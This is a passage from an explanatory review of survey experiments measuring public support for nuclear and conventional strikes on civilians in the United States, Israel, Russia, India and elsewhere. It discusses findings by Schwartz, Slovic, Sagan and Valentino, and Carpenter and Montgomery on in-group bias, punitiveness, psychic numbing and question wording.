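| Conventional | 72.8 | about 49 | 23.5 |

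Americans approved of a Russian strike less than an American one whichever weapon was used, and the two gaps, 16 and 23.5 points, are not statistically distinguishable. Their lower approval of a Russian nuclear strike therefore reflects their feelings about Russia more than their feelings about nuclear weapons. They also showed some aversion to nuclear weapons, since their approval of an American strike was 10 points lower when it was nuclear, about the same as the 11-point gap in preference in the 2015 Iran survey.

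### Why approval of an ally's strike counts against a taboo

A taboo on nuclear weapons would apply to anyone who used them. Americans who held it would condemn a French strike as firmly as an American one, so approval of both would be equally low. Approval was indeed equal, but at a level that is hard to reconcile with a taboo. More than half of respondents approved of the strike on the laboratory whether their own country or a friendly one carried it out.

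The results for Russia and Pakistan are also hard to fit with a taboo. People who consider an act unthinkable would reject it whoever committed it, especially an enemy. Yet approval changed with the attacker, although the laboratory, the weapon and the number of dead were the same in every version. Even for the enemies' strikes, between 37 and 47 percent approved.

Schwartz explains the pattern through in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. People may see violence that protects the group as morally right, and may count allies as part of the group. In the June experiment, 89 percent of those who thought the strike ethical approved of it, compared with 17 percent of those who thought it unethical. But Schwartz acknowledges that people may approve first and then call the strike ethical to justify their answer. Before collecting data, he had predicted that Americans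 would approve less of an ally's strike than of their own country's. He was surprised to find equal approval and came up with the in-group explanation afterwards, so it needs testing on new data.

The groups were also small, with about 200 people in each. Chance alone can produce a gap of up to about ten points between groups of that size, so the June experiment could have missed a modest preference for an American strike over a French one. It would probably have detected the revulsion that Dulles feared.

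It is harder to say whether Dulles was wrong about the allies themselves. He worried about how Europeans would judge an American strike, while Schwartz mostly asked how Americans would judge a strike by someone else. Only the Indian respondents judged an American strike as foreigners, and the target in their scenario was a terrorist group that many countries regard as an enemy. People in Paris or Berlin could react very differently to a strike on a city in a war that allies had opposed.

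### Israel

Israelis were the most hawkish of the four publics in the Libya experiment. The Jerusalem Post's *Poll* reports that Israel also had the lowest support for destroying nuclear weapons in an undated multi-country survey, and that about three-quarters of Israelis said they would feel safer if they knew for certain that their country had such weapons. These findings are about having nuclear weapons, not using them.

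Horschig (2021) studied nuclear use directly in her doctoral dissertation, with survey experiments in Israel and the United States on a preemptive nuclear strike against a foreign country. A preemptive strike aims to hit an enemy before it can attack, so it is first use even if those who order it consider it self-defence.

In an experiment, Horschig found high support for nuclear use among Israelis who faced a threat to their security. Reminding respondents of their own mortality raised support further. She argues that people who feel their existence is threatened set aside moral principles they would otherwise keep and favor an aggressive response that seems likely to destroy the source of the danger. A government could exploit this reaction by exaggerating a threat.

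Her sample included Arab citizens of Israel, whom she says most Israeli studies leave out. They tend to be much less willing to support military force, so leaving them out would overstate how hawkish Israelis are as a whole. She found high support even with them included, and similar support among Americans who faced an existential threat. In the Libya experiment, by contrast, Israelis were more willing than Americans to use a nuclear weapon. Israelis may react more strongly to a story about a terrorist attack on Tel Aviv than Americans do to one about Washington, and the difference may shrink once both publics believe their survival is at risk. No experiment has tested that directly.

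Horschig expects that Israelis would support nuclear retaliation even more than a first strike, and that support would grow in a real emergency. Both predictions are plausible, but her experiment did not test either one.

### Russia

The American and Indian scenarios describe targets that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked Russians about a much more dangerous war, against NATO in the Baltic states. In their first experiment, published in 2023, Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one. Schwartz considers this an easy test of the norm, since fear of NATO's nuclear weapons would be reason enough to object.

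Smetana and Onderco repeated the work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, using a representative sample and an analysis plan registered in advance. By then, Russian politicians and commentators had long been threatening nuclear strikes, and many observers feared the threats had made the idea seem normal. According to *New Publication*, Peace Research Center Prague's announcement of the study, approval of nuclear use against NATO had not changed significantly since before the invasion.

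Smetana and Onderco suggest that the threats may have made nuclear use more familiar while the war made Russians more worried about retaliation, and that these changes may have cancelled each other out. The average could also have stayed stable because neither change had much effect on ordinary people.

The second study also included a war with Ukraine over Crimea. Respondents disapproved of nuclear use there about as much as against NATO. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so fear of Ukrainian nuclear retaliation cannot explain the disapproval. But respondents may have expected NATO to step in, or may have disliked using nuclear weapons so close to home and on land their government claims. The Crimea result makes it less likely that Russians object to nuclear use only because they fear nuclear retaliation, but it does not rule that out.

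Russians may also not answer such questions honestly. Since 2022 they have risked prosecution for criticising the armed forces, and a stranger's questions about nuclear war may feel like a test of loyalty. Someone who wanted to sound patriotic would probably overstate support for a strike, in which case real disapproval is higher than the survey shows. But official Russian doctrine presents nuclear weapons as a last resort, so a cautious person might think disapproval the safer answer. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable than the overall levels of support, provided that fear affects each group in the same way.

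### China, India and Pakistan

Published accounts of Chinese opinion disagree. Naomi Egel and R. Lincoln Hines ran an online survey of Chinese views on nuclear weapons in 2021, one of the few on the subject. Horschig writes that Chinese citizens strongly oppose using nuclear weapons under any circumstances. Schwartz wrote in Lawfare that survey experiments in China, as in several Western countries, show that majorities or near-majorities support their own government using nuclear weapons under certain conditions. He made the same claim in an interview with Hazelton, in *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, where the condition was that the strike would make the military more effective or save the lives of the country's soldiers.

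Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different questions. The Italian survey suggests that people may reject nuclear use in general but accept it when a story gives them a reason. Without that explanation, the two descriptions contradict each other, and neither reliably shows what the Chinese public would accept in a war. China's government has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Cautious respondents can safely repeat that promise, so a Chinese survey may overstate opposition to first use, whereas a Russian one may overstate support for it.

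India has a similar policy of no first use, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks. A majority of Indians nevertheless approved of an Indian nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory, which suggests that many either do not know their government's policy or do not think it applies to terrorists. Pakistan appears in Schwartz's experiments only as an attacker. None of the experiments described here included Pakistani respondents, although Pakistan has fought several wars with India and has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

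### How far the results can be compared

The table covers the experiments that use the laboratory story or the Iran story. The support column gives the percentage who approved of the strike, except in the first row, which gives willingness to use the nuclear weapon.

| Public and year | Nuclear strike in the story | Deaths stated | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France, Israel (published 2022) | By own government, on a chemical weapons laboratory in Libya | 2,700 | Majority or near-majority in each; highest in Israel, lowest in Britain | Dill and colleagues |
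| United States, June 2021 | On an Islamic State atomic laboratory | 1,000, unintended | By the United States 53.8; France 54.3; Pakistan about 44; Russia about 40 | Schwartz |
| India, September 2021 | Same | 1,000, unintended | By India 55.7; the United States 54.5; Pakistan about 37 | Schwartz |
| United States, December 2021 | Same | 1,000, unintended | By the United States 62.9; Russia about 47 | Schwartz |
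| United States, July 2021 | On an Iranian city, to force surrender | 100,000, deliberate | By the United States 53.7; Israel 48.9 | Schwartz |
| United States, July 2015 | Same | 100,000, deliberate | By the United States just over 59 | Sagan and Valentino |

Comparisons within a row are the safest, because everyone in it read nearly the same story at about the same time. Comparisons between rows can mislead. In the summer of 2021, Americans approved of the strike on the laboratory and the strike on the Iranian city at almost the same rate, but the Iranian strike would also have ended a war that was killing American soldiers. That benefit may have offset the additional deaths, so the similar rates don't show that Americans cared equally little about 1,000 deaths and 100,000.

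Approval of an American nuclear strike on the laboratory was 9 points higher among Americans surveyed in December 2021 than among those surveyed in June, though both groups read the same story. A gap that large is close to the most that chance would usually produce between groups of this size. It is also larger than any difference between Indians and Americans in approval of a strike by their own country, so either public could be somewhat more approving than the other, and these surveys might not detect it.

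## Why do people support killing so many civilians?

In several countries, many people will back a nuclear strike that kills civilians if a story gives them a reason to. Researchers have proposed five explanations for this, and each predicts a different pattern in the answers:

- People weigh military results, so support should depend on whether the strike works and how soon it ends the war.
- People value their compatriots' lives above foreigners' lives, so support should rise with the number of their own soldiers at risk.
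- People want retribution, so support should be highest among those who favour harsh punishment in other matters.
- People's feelings weaken as the number of victims grows, which psychologists call psychic numbing, so support should hardly fall when the death toll rises from 100,000 to 2 million.
- People judge a strike against the other options they have seen, so support should grow when they meet a worse option first or alongside it.

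Several of these could be true at once, and different people could have different motives.

### Fourteen versions of one war

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2026, tests most of them in a single survey. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and four colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays volunteers to answer surveys online, and asked for equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans.

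The respondents read Sagan and Valentino's story about a war with Iran, but the researchers changed the numbers. If the ground war continued, between 100 and 40,000 more American soldiers would die, depending on the version. One version gave no figure and instead described political tension and public opposition at home caused by the long war. The nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians, and in nearly every version it would save all those soldiers. The United States would win the war either way.

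The table shows the percentage who preferred the strike, calculated from the counts in the study's supplement. Each figure comes from about 200 people. The researchers also ran two versions in which the strike would save only some of the soldiers.

| Further American deaths expected | Strike kills 100,000 | Strike kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
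| 8,000 | 35.5 | 31.9 |
| 20,000 | 45.9 | 35.9 |
| 40,000 | 50.0 | 35.9 |

### Why fewer people chose the strike than in 2015

The versions with 20,000 expected deaths closely repeat the 2015 experiment, but the share of people preferring the smaller strike was about 10 points lower, and the share preferring the larger one was about 12 points lower. Two other repeats also found less support. Schwartz ran one in 2021. The other, reported in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row* (Slovic, Mertz and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 444 Americans through Prolific in August 2019.

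| Survey | Measure | Strike kills 100,000 | Strike kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Preference | 55.6 | 47.7 |
| July 2015 | Approval | just over 59 | just over 59 |
| August 2019 | Approval | 34.5 | 33.9 |
| July 2021 | Preference | 40 | – |
| September 2024 | Preference | 45.9 | 35.9 |

YouGov built the 2015 sample to represent the American public, while the 2024 sample consisted of Prolific volunteers who were 41 years old on average, 85 percent of whom had at least some college education. Their age probably lowered support a little, since older people were more likely to back the strike in both 2015 and 2019. Their education probably made little difference, because people with college degrees approved only slightly more often than people without them in the 2019 survey.

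Wording explains part of the gap in approval. In 2015, respondents marked a six-point scale on which the four middle points had no labels. In 2019, every point had a label, such as "slightly approve". When Slovic and colleagues tried both scales that year, more people approved on the scale with fewer labels, perhaps because it is easier to mark a number than to say you approve of bombing civilians. The labels cannot explain the lower preference for the strike in 2024, when respondents chose directly between it and the ground war. But the stories also differed, as the 2015 version said 10,000 American soldiers had already died in the invasion, while the published 2024 version says only that many had been killed.

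The date of a survey may also affect its results. Slovic and colleagues suggest that Democrats in 2019 were less willing to approve of a strike that Donald Trump would presumably order than they had been when Barack Obama was president. Distrust of Trump is a weaker explanation for the September 2024 result, because Joe Biden was president then. The preference figures also don't fall steadily over time, and were higher in 2024 than in 2021. The surveys differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The overall level of support is therefore uncertain, but the five explanations can still be tested by comparing groups within one survey.

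### The lives of American soldiers

Support for the strike grew as more American soldiers were at risk, which is consistent with people giving their compatriots' lives extra weight. Wanting a quick victory probably wasn't the main reason, because only about one in seven people preferred the strike in the version that gave no figure for American deaths, even though it would also have ended that war sooner.

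The increase in support between the version with no figure and the one with 100 expected deaths is weaker evidence than the rest. The researchers conclude that even 100 expected deaths "sharply increased support", but the increase was only 7 or 8 points. They also added the version without a figure a month later, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the others. That version left out the number and also gave political trouble as the consequence of continuing the war. The increase between 100 and 40,000 deaths comes from random assignment and is large, at 29 points for the smaller strike and 13 for the larger one.

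In two of the versions, the strike would kill 100 Iranians for each American it saved, but more people chose it when both numbers were larger. Support was 25.5 percent when the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 1,000 Americans, and 35.9 percent when it would kill 2 million to save 20,000. So people did not weigh American and Iranian lives at a fixed rate, and the extra Americans saved counted for more than the extra Iranians killed.

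Each additional American death also raised support by less than the one before. Raising the number of soldiers at risk from 100 to 40,000, a 400-fold increase, only slightly more than doubled support for the smaller strike. Prospect theory, an account of risky choices by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, predicts this pattern. The researchers tested it by comparing a strike that cut expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero with one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. Both saved 8,000 soldiers, but people were more willing to use the bomb when it cut deaths to zero. The researchers put the probability that this difference was real at 98 percent. Another possible reason for the difference is that respondents may have thought the bomb less useful if it left 12,000 soldiers to die, because it would not have solved the military problem.

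Military results mattered to those who chose the strike. Among people who saw the smaller strike first and chose it throughout the survey, 91 percent called its likely effectiveness in ending the war and saving American lives moderately or very important, compared with 24 percent of those who consistently chose the ground war. People also care about casualties and the type of weapon. In the experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents favoured strikes with fewer casualties even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. When casualties and effectiveness were equal, they liked nuclear weapons least, even less than chemical and biological ones.

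The results for women partly fit Sagan's explanation that they are more protective of people close to them. In all ten versions that gave a number of American deaths and promised to save every soldier, women were more likely than men to choose the strike. The widest gap came at 8,000 deaths, where 46 percent of women and 26 percent of men preferred the smaller strike. In the versions without a figure for American deaths, men were more likely to choose it, by 2 and 5 points. The study calls this a reversal, but differences that small could easily be due to chance in groups of about 100, so it is safer to say that women's greater support disappeared. Women who chose the strike were more likely than men to say that their preference was slight.

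The 2019 survey does not fit this account. Its respondents also weighed 20,000 American lives against an Iranian city, but 38 percent of men and only 30 percent of women approved of the strike. The sample was small enough that the gap could be due to chance, so the survey does not refute the 2024 result. It is still a reason to doubt that women always react this way when soldiers are at risk.

### Punishing the enemy

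War on the Rocks suggested that a desire for retribution explained the 2015 results, because the urge to retaliate is strongest when someone else has attacked first. To test this, researchers have looked at punitiveness, a general inclination to favour harsh punishment. The 2024 survey measured it with eight questions, on the death penalty, belief in Hell, whether some people deserve to suffer, whether the country needs a mighty leader to destroy sinfulness, abortion, gun rights, the southern border and Confederate monuments. Respondents scored a point for each answer the researchers considered punitive.

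Ten percent of people who scored 0 or 1 on punitiveness preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 47 percent of those who scored 5 or more. For the larger strike, the figures were 8 and 43 percent. Even when only 100 American soldiers were at risk, more than 40 percent of highly punitive people chose to bomb the city.

Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to prefer the strike, but most of that gap disappears among people with similar punitiveness scores. The table shows the percentage who preferred the smaller strike, with the number of people in brackets.

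| Punitiveness | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–1) | 9.9 (353) | 23.1 (13) |
| Medium (2–4) | 33.3 (204) | 37.8 (180) |
| High (5–8) | 46.7 (45) | 46.9 (382) |
| All | 20.6 (602) | 43.5 (575) |

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* goes too far in concluding that what looks like a partisan difference is better understood as a psychological one. Guns, abortion and the border are among the issues that divide the two parties, so a score based partly on them also measures how Republican someone's opinions are. Comparing people with the same score therefore automatically removes much of the party difference. A fairer test would use a score based only on questions about punishment, such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. The researchers acknowledge that their questions overlap with party identity and with authoritarianism.

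When the story gave no figure for American deaths, fewer than 20 percent of highly punitive people chose to bomb Iran, even though Iran had started the war. Punitiveness alone was therefore not enough to make most of them want the strike. Their support rose sharply when the story said that more soldiers would die. They may have wanted to protect the soldiers, or the expected deaths may have made them angrier.

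One small group gives clearer evidence of retribution. Later in the survey, respondents could choose among the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and one that would kill 2 million. Of the 388 people who had first chosen the smaller strike, 45 now preferred the larger one. These 45 made up less than 4 percent of everyone who had seen the smaller strike first. Both strikes would save the same number of soldiers, so protecting troops cannot explain the change. Some of the 45 may have thought the larger strike more likely to force a surrender, but 73 percent of them were highly punitive, and many people who chose the larger strike wrote of anger and a desire to punish Iran.

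People who want to punish an enemy often believe that doing so is right. Slovic and colleagues call this "virtuous violence", Alan Fiske and Tage Rai's term for harm that people commit because they consider it morally right. In the 2019 survey, 87 percent of those who thought the strike was ethical and held Iran's leaders responsible for the civilian deaths approved of it. Approval was also much higher among people who felt distant from Iranians. Respondents showed how close they felt to Iranians by choosing from pairs of circles. Of those who chose circles that did not touch, 47 percent approved of the strike, compared with about one in ten of those who chose the circles that overlapped most.

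The same attitudes predicted support for a conventional attack. In a second survey, 219 people read that Iran had shot down an American surveillance plane and killed its pilot, and that a retaliatory missile strike could kill 150 Iranians. Just over a third favoured the strike, and they again tended to be Republicans who supported the death penalty, gun rights and immigration raids. Punitiveness therefore seems to predict support for deadly retaliation in general, not just for nuclear strikes.

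People may form such moral beliefs after making their choice, as Schwartz acknowledged about his own respondents. CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, wrote in its summary of the 2015 study that the prospect of more civilian deaths seemed to strengthen people's belief in retribution and in the victims' complicity, as a way of justifying their choice.

Rathbun and Stein (2020), in *Greater Goods*, dispute the common assumption that morality always restrains people from using nuclear weapons. They argue that a moral belief about foreign policy need not put outsiders' welfare first. They found more support for nuclear use among people who valued retribution, loyalty to the group and respect for authority, all of which can be sincere moral commitments. A supporter of the strike may therefore have strong moral views that give little protection to enemy civilians.

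### Whether 2 million deaths feel worse than 100,000

The evidence for psychic numbing is that support often barely changes when the strike kills 20 times as many people. In 2015 and 2019, approval was almost the same for both death tolls. In 2024, 31.6 percent preferred the smaller strike and 27.6 percent the larger one, averaged over all the versions in the table of American deaths, so 1.9 million more deaths reduced support by only 4 points.

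But support can stay steady as the death toll rises even if people's feelings are not numb. People who think nuclear weapons are always wrong will reject both strikes, and people who would do anything to save American soldiers will accept both, however vividly they imagine the victims. Average support can change only if people between these positions change their answers.

In the 2024 results, the number of civilians killed made no difference to support when 100 or 1,000 American soldiers were at risk. With 40,000 at risk, support was 14 points lower for a strike that killed 2 million civilians than for one that killed 100,000. Respondents' comments suggest that they were comparing the number of soldiers at risk with the number of civilians killed. One person wrote that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok". The soldiers at risk equaled 40% of the civilian deaths in the smaller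 strike but only 2% in the larger one.

When people saw the two strikes together, 259 of the 338 who had first chosen to kill 2 million civilians switched to the strike that would kill 100,000. The researchers say this is because large numbers are hard to judge alone and easier to judge side by side. If this kind of numbing is the cause, people care about the additional victims but do not feel their importance until something draws attention to it. Consistent with this, Koch and Wells (2021) found that vivid information about a nuclear attack lowered support for one, according to the War Prevention Initiative.

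### Adding a smaller bomb

The second choice also changed how many people wanted to use a nuclear weapon at all. Half of the respondents had first chosen between a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people. Of these 1,226 respondents, 338 (27.6 percent) had chosen the strike and 888 the ground war. The researchers then told them that the military had revised its plan and could bomb either of two places in the city, killing 100,000 people at one or 2 million at the other.

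Of the 338 people who had wanted to bomb, 259 moved to the smaller strike, 56 stayed with the larger one and 23 switched to the ground war. Of the 888 who had preferred the ground war, 169 now chose the smaller strike and 7 the larger one. In total, 491 people, or 40.0 percent, now favoured a nuclear strike.

We would expect some increase even without a psychological effect, because a person who would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million should turn down the larger strike and then choose the smaller one when it becomes available. The other half of the respondents saw only the smaller strike at first, and 31.6 percent chose it, 4 points more than chose the larger strike. That difference is a rough estimate of the share of people who would accept only the smaller strike.

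By the end, both halves had the same three options, but 40.0 percent of those who had started with the larger strike chose a nuclear attack, compared with 32.2 percent of those who had started with the smaller one. The researchers assigned the starting option at random, so the difference of about 8 points is the effect of seeing the larger strike first. That effect accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 12-point rise. Some people, including one who called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain", found 100,000 deaths easier to accept after considering 2 million.

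The researchers had also expected a decoy effect, in which adding the larger strike, a clearly worse option, would make the smaller one more attractive to people who had seen the smaller one first. Instead, support for the smaller strike fell from 31.6 to 28.2 percent. Thirty-nine people moved to it from the ground war, but 36 moved the other way and 45 moved up to the larger strike. So adding a more extreme option does not automatically make people more willing to use a nuclear weapon, and its effect depended on whether they had started with it.

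Comparing the strikes even made some people more reluctant. Several of those who went back to the ground war wrote that innocent people would die in either attack, and one wrote that "no human life is worth more than another".

### What respondents wrote

After the second choice, respondents explained their decision in a short paragraph. A companion analysis used a computer program to find groups of words that tended to occur together in 2,422 of these paragraphs, and identified ten patterns of reasoning. Most answers contained several patterns. The table groups respondents by their most prominent pattern and shows the percentage who chose each option.

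| Main reasoning | Share of respondents | Ground war | Strike killing 100,000 | Strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack invites others | 22.8 | 98.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| It is wrong to kill innocent people | 22.7 | 94.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| American lives are worth more | 13.7 | 5.7 | 84.0 | 10.2 |
| The choice is difficult | 10.1 | 28.7 | 70.5 | 0.8 |
| Humanitarian rights and ethics | 8.6 | 88.9 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
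| It is time for payback | 8.2 | 18.2 | 55.1 | 26.8 |
| A quick end to the war is worth it | 7.7 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 5.9 |
| Fewer people would die in total | 4.5 | 37.0 | 62.0 | 0.9 |
| Avoid civilian deaths where possible | 1.0 | 58.3 | 37.5 | 4.2 |
| Strategy, ethics and reputation together | 0.8 | 70.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Among those who chose either strike, roughly 313 people wrote mainly about the value of American lives, compared with 162 who wrote mainly about payback. This fits the experiment's finding that support depended heavily on the number of soldiers at risk. But people who wrote about payback made up nearly half of the small group who wanted to kill 2 million. A desire for payback seems to explain the most extreme choices better than it explains ordinary support for a strike.

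Some opponents objected for practical rather than moral reasons. As many of them wrote about the danger of encouraging other nuclear attacks as about the wrong of killing innocent people. Press and colleagues found the same fear among opponents of a strike on the Syrian laboratory.

Respondents wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may have given reasons that sounded respectable. Few people would want to admit that they wanted revenge, so the true share who did could be larger than 8 percent.

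### Is it a bias to put one's own soldiers first?

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* treats in-group bias and psychic numbing as distorting decisions about nuclear weapons. A bias in this sense is an error in reasoning that people would want to correct if they noticed it.

Some of the results look like errors in reasoning. People given the same three options answered differently depending on which strike they had seen first, which is not a good reason to bomb a city. It is also hard to justify giving less weight to 1.9 million deaths only because no smaller death toll is shown for comparison. People who learned that their answers depended on such things would have good reason to reconsider them.

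Preferring to save one's own soldiers can reflect a moral belief. Many people believe that they owe more to their compatriots than to strangers, just as parents owe more to their own children, and that a government owes most to the soldiers it has sent to fight. Rathbun and Stein's argument that loyalty to a group can be a moral value in itself supports this view. Calling the preference a bias assumes that a clear-thinking person would count every life equally, which is itself a moral position that no survey can show to be correct.

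The preference can still be wrong even if it isn't a bias. A duty to protect compatriots does not obviously include a right to kill other people's civilians on purpose, and there is no such right under the principle of noncombatant immunity. Parents may feed their own children before a neighbour's, but they may not kill the neighbour's children to get the food. Several respondents who chose the ground war made the related point that soldiers, unlike the civilians, had accepted the risk of dying.

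"Bias" therefore describes the effects of order and presentation much better than it describes loyalty to one's own side. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The study recommends that anyone deciding on nuclear use should always have real non-nuclear options, time to deliberate and advisers whose job is to disagree. These measures could help people whose choice depends on how the options are presented. They would do less to change the minds of people who have thought about it and still value an American soldier's life above the lives of many Iranians. Of the 388 people who first chose to kill 100,000 civilians, 307 made the same choice again after seeing all the options.

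## How firm are these answers?

The people who chose the strike twice in the 2024 survey gave their second answer soon after the first, with the same story still in mind. Other researchers have changed the questions that come before the story, the answers people may give, and what people know about the weapon. Support has usually fallen in these studies, and scholars disagree about what that means.

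### Asking about law and ethics first

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studies the laws of war, told her university's news office that the 2015 results "rang not quite true." She and Alexander Montgomery of Reed College therefore reran the Iran scenario. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they conclude that Americans believe strongly that targeting civilians is wrong, and that a majority would probably oppose it in a real war.

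*Americans to Trump*, published by OpenGlobalRights, gives early figures from the rerun. YouGov surveyed 2,500 Americans, who read the version of the story in which the strike would kill 100,000 civilians. The strike was saturation bombing, the conventional bombing of a whole city as in the Second World War, so the rerun tests noncombatant immunity but barely tests the nuclear taboo.

One group answered Sagan and Valentino's question in its original wording. The researchers also asked some groups whether the law allows armed forces to attack civilians intentionally, and told some respondents that it never does. Others first rated how much they agreed that such attacks are wrong. Another group wrote in their own words what they would do as president.

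| Group | Favoured the strike (percent) |
|---|---|
| Answered the original question | 57 |
| First rated the statement that attacking civilians is wrong | 46 |
| Wrote freely what they would do as president | 34 |
| Knew that attacking civilians is illegal | 45 |
| Thought that it is legal | 72 |

The most telling result is the drop from 57 percent support in one group to 46 percent in a separate group that was asked the ethical question first. Neither group had heard an argument against the strike. The question alone lowered support by 11 points, as much as making the weapon nuclear did in 2015.

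The 27-point gap between people who knew the law and those who did not is weaker evidence, because respondents sorted themselves into those groups. People who know the Geneva Conventions may differ from others in education or politics, and some who wanted the strike may have persuaded themselves that it was legal. About 80 percent of respondents knew that attacking civilians is a war crime, so if the two groups include everyone who answered the legal question, overall support among them was about 50 percent, only 7 points below the group that answered the original question.

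About 80 percent agreed, strongly or somewhat, that it is always wrong to attack civilians, yet 46 percent of those who had just considered the question chose to bomb the city. Even if everyone who disagreed or was unsure chose the strike, they would account for only 20 of those 46 points. The other 26 must have come from people who had just called such attacks wrong, so at least about a third of those who endorsed the principle still chose the strike.

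### Whether a forgotten norm is a weak one

Sagan and Valentino replied in a published debate, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* They restated their claim as conditional, arguing that most Americans do not treat nuclear first use as taboo when an enemy has provoked the United States and American soldiers' lives are at stake. They also called Americans' commitment to noncombatant immunity "shallow". They recalled that they had found the public's answers deeply troubling and had called for research on ways to blunt such instincts.

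Carpenter and Montgomery's ethical question is one such way, so its success does not refute the 2015 study. A norm that people neglect until someone mentions it can fairly be called shallow. When the rerun used the original wording, a majority again supported the strike, though it was smaller than the 67 percent who chose the conventional bombing in 2015.

The rerun does undermine using that majority to predict opinion in a real war. Carpenter and Montgomery argued in OpenGlobalRights that no real debate about bombing a city would happen in such an "information vacuum". Politicians, human rights groups and international organisations would all bring up the law, and Americans tend to trust what these sources tell them. If one survey question can turn a majority into a minority, weeks of public argument might shift opinion further.

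How firm these answers are depends on what other arguments people hear. Nobody in the survey argued against the reminder about ethics, whereas a president who wanted to bomb a city would have lawyers and spokesmen to defend the decision. Truman described Hiroshima to the American public as a military base. A survey in which one official calls the strike a war crime and another calls it lawful and necessary would better test how well the norm against such strikes holds up.

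Other evidence suggests that the norm has some force even when nobody mentions it. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites research in which people's choices about wartime attacks often matched the principles of international law, although the survey did not mention legality. In that research, only the wish to keep American military casualties low overrode those principles. The Iran story centers on that same wish, which counts against Carpenter and Montgomery's more hopeful conclusion.

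Sagan and Valentino therefore showed that a majority can support killing civilians if the choice is narrow and nobody mentions the law. Carpenter and Montgomery showed that it takes little to break up that majority. The two pairs disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and Sagan and colleagues stress that both sides want to find out how to strengthen norms against killing civilians.

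### What people learn from the survey itself

The order of the questions also affects what people say about the law. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) examined whether surveys like the one on Iran change people's beliefs about the law. They asked some respondents whether bombing civilians was legal before they considered the Iran scenario, and others afterwards. According to UMass Amherst, those who considered the scenario first were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal.

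This has at least two possible explanations. Some respondents may have chosen the strike and then adjusted their view of the law to fit, much as people may call a strike ethical after approving of it. Others may have reasonably inferred from the story that the strike was legal, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff present the bombing to the president as one of two options, and a reader could well assume that generals do not propose war crimes. These respondents would have chosen what they took to be a lawful attack, but the original survey would have counted them as willing to break the rule.

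Carpenter and colleagues also found that reporting earlier survey results can inflate support for war crimes. People who learn that most of their compatriots would bomb the city may conclude that this view is respectable. If so, news stories about the 2015 study could have strengthened the attitude that troubled its authors. However, an effect measured within one survey may fade quickly.

### The answers that people could not give

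When Carpenter and Montgomery let respondents answer freely, nearly half rejected both the ground war and the strike. They proposed withdrawing, negotiating, or bombing only military targets, and some said they would never have got into a war with Iran. Another 34 percent supported the strike, and the remaining fifth or so would have continued the ground war.

The 34 percent is close to what other researchers found. When they added the option of a peace deal or a withdrawal to the nuclear version, between a third and two-fifths favoured the strike. The surveys differ in weapon, year and method, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that about a third of Americans would choose the bombing when they can see another way out, and that the rest of the headline majority chose it because they disliked the ground war more.

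Critics of the forced choice conclude that it exaggerates support, but some of the answers it rules out would not help a president in the situation the story describes. After 10,000 deaths it is too late to avoid starting the war, and an enemy may refuse to negotiate. A forced choice shows what people choose when they have no other options, and leaders do sometimes tell the public that there are none. The open question is a better guide to what people would ask their government to do.

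The rerun also gave respondents no way to say they were unsure. They marked one of six points between continuing the ground war and striking the city, with no midpoint, and someone who leaned slightly towards the strike counted the same as someone who was certain. This inflates both support and opposition, so it produces a false majority only if undecided people lean more to one side. Either way, it makes the public look more decided than it is. When Pew asked about Hiroshima in 2025 and offered "not sure" as an answer, a third of respondents chose it.

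The Iran story also leaves little doubt about what the bombing would achieve, so respondents were judging a more favorable option than a real president would have. Carpenter and Montgomery went further in OpenGlobalRights and flatly denied that targeting a city can end a war, though they gave no evidence there. In the North Korea survey, support for the conventional strike fell when its odds of success were worse. Support in the Iran survey would probably have been lower too if the story had acknowledged that Iran might fight on after losing a city.

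The scenario also leaves out ways the strike could hurt the United States afterward. Allies could leave, courts could bring charges, and other countries could take the attack as permission to use nuclear weapons themselves. Some respondents think of these consequences anyway, as the many opponents who worried about precedent did, but others may not. Most of these omissions make the strike look more attractive, although a real war would also bring the anger and fear that Sagan and Valentino expected to raise support.

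### Knowing what the weapon does

The Iran story gives the number of civilians killed but hardly describes how they die. In 2021, Koch and Wells tested whether knowing this affects people's support for nuclear use. According to Allison and colleagues' summary, both moral thinking and self-interest can reduce support once people know the consequences. People may recoil from what happens to the victims, or they may realise that the same thing could happen at home, which was a real danger in Koch and Wells's scenario because the enemy had nuclear weapons.

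The effects of nuclear weapons are not widely known. For example, Allison and colleagues cite an estimate that the warhead on a standard American Minuteman III missile could cause first-degree burns 13 kilometres from the explosion. A respondent who imagines a very large conventional bomb is answering a different question from one who has that distance in mind.

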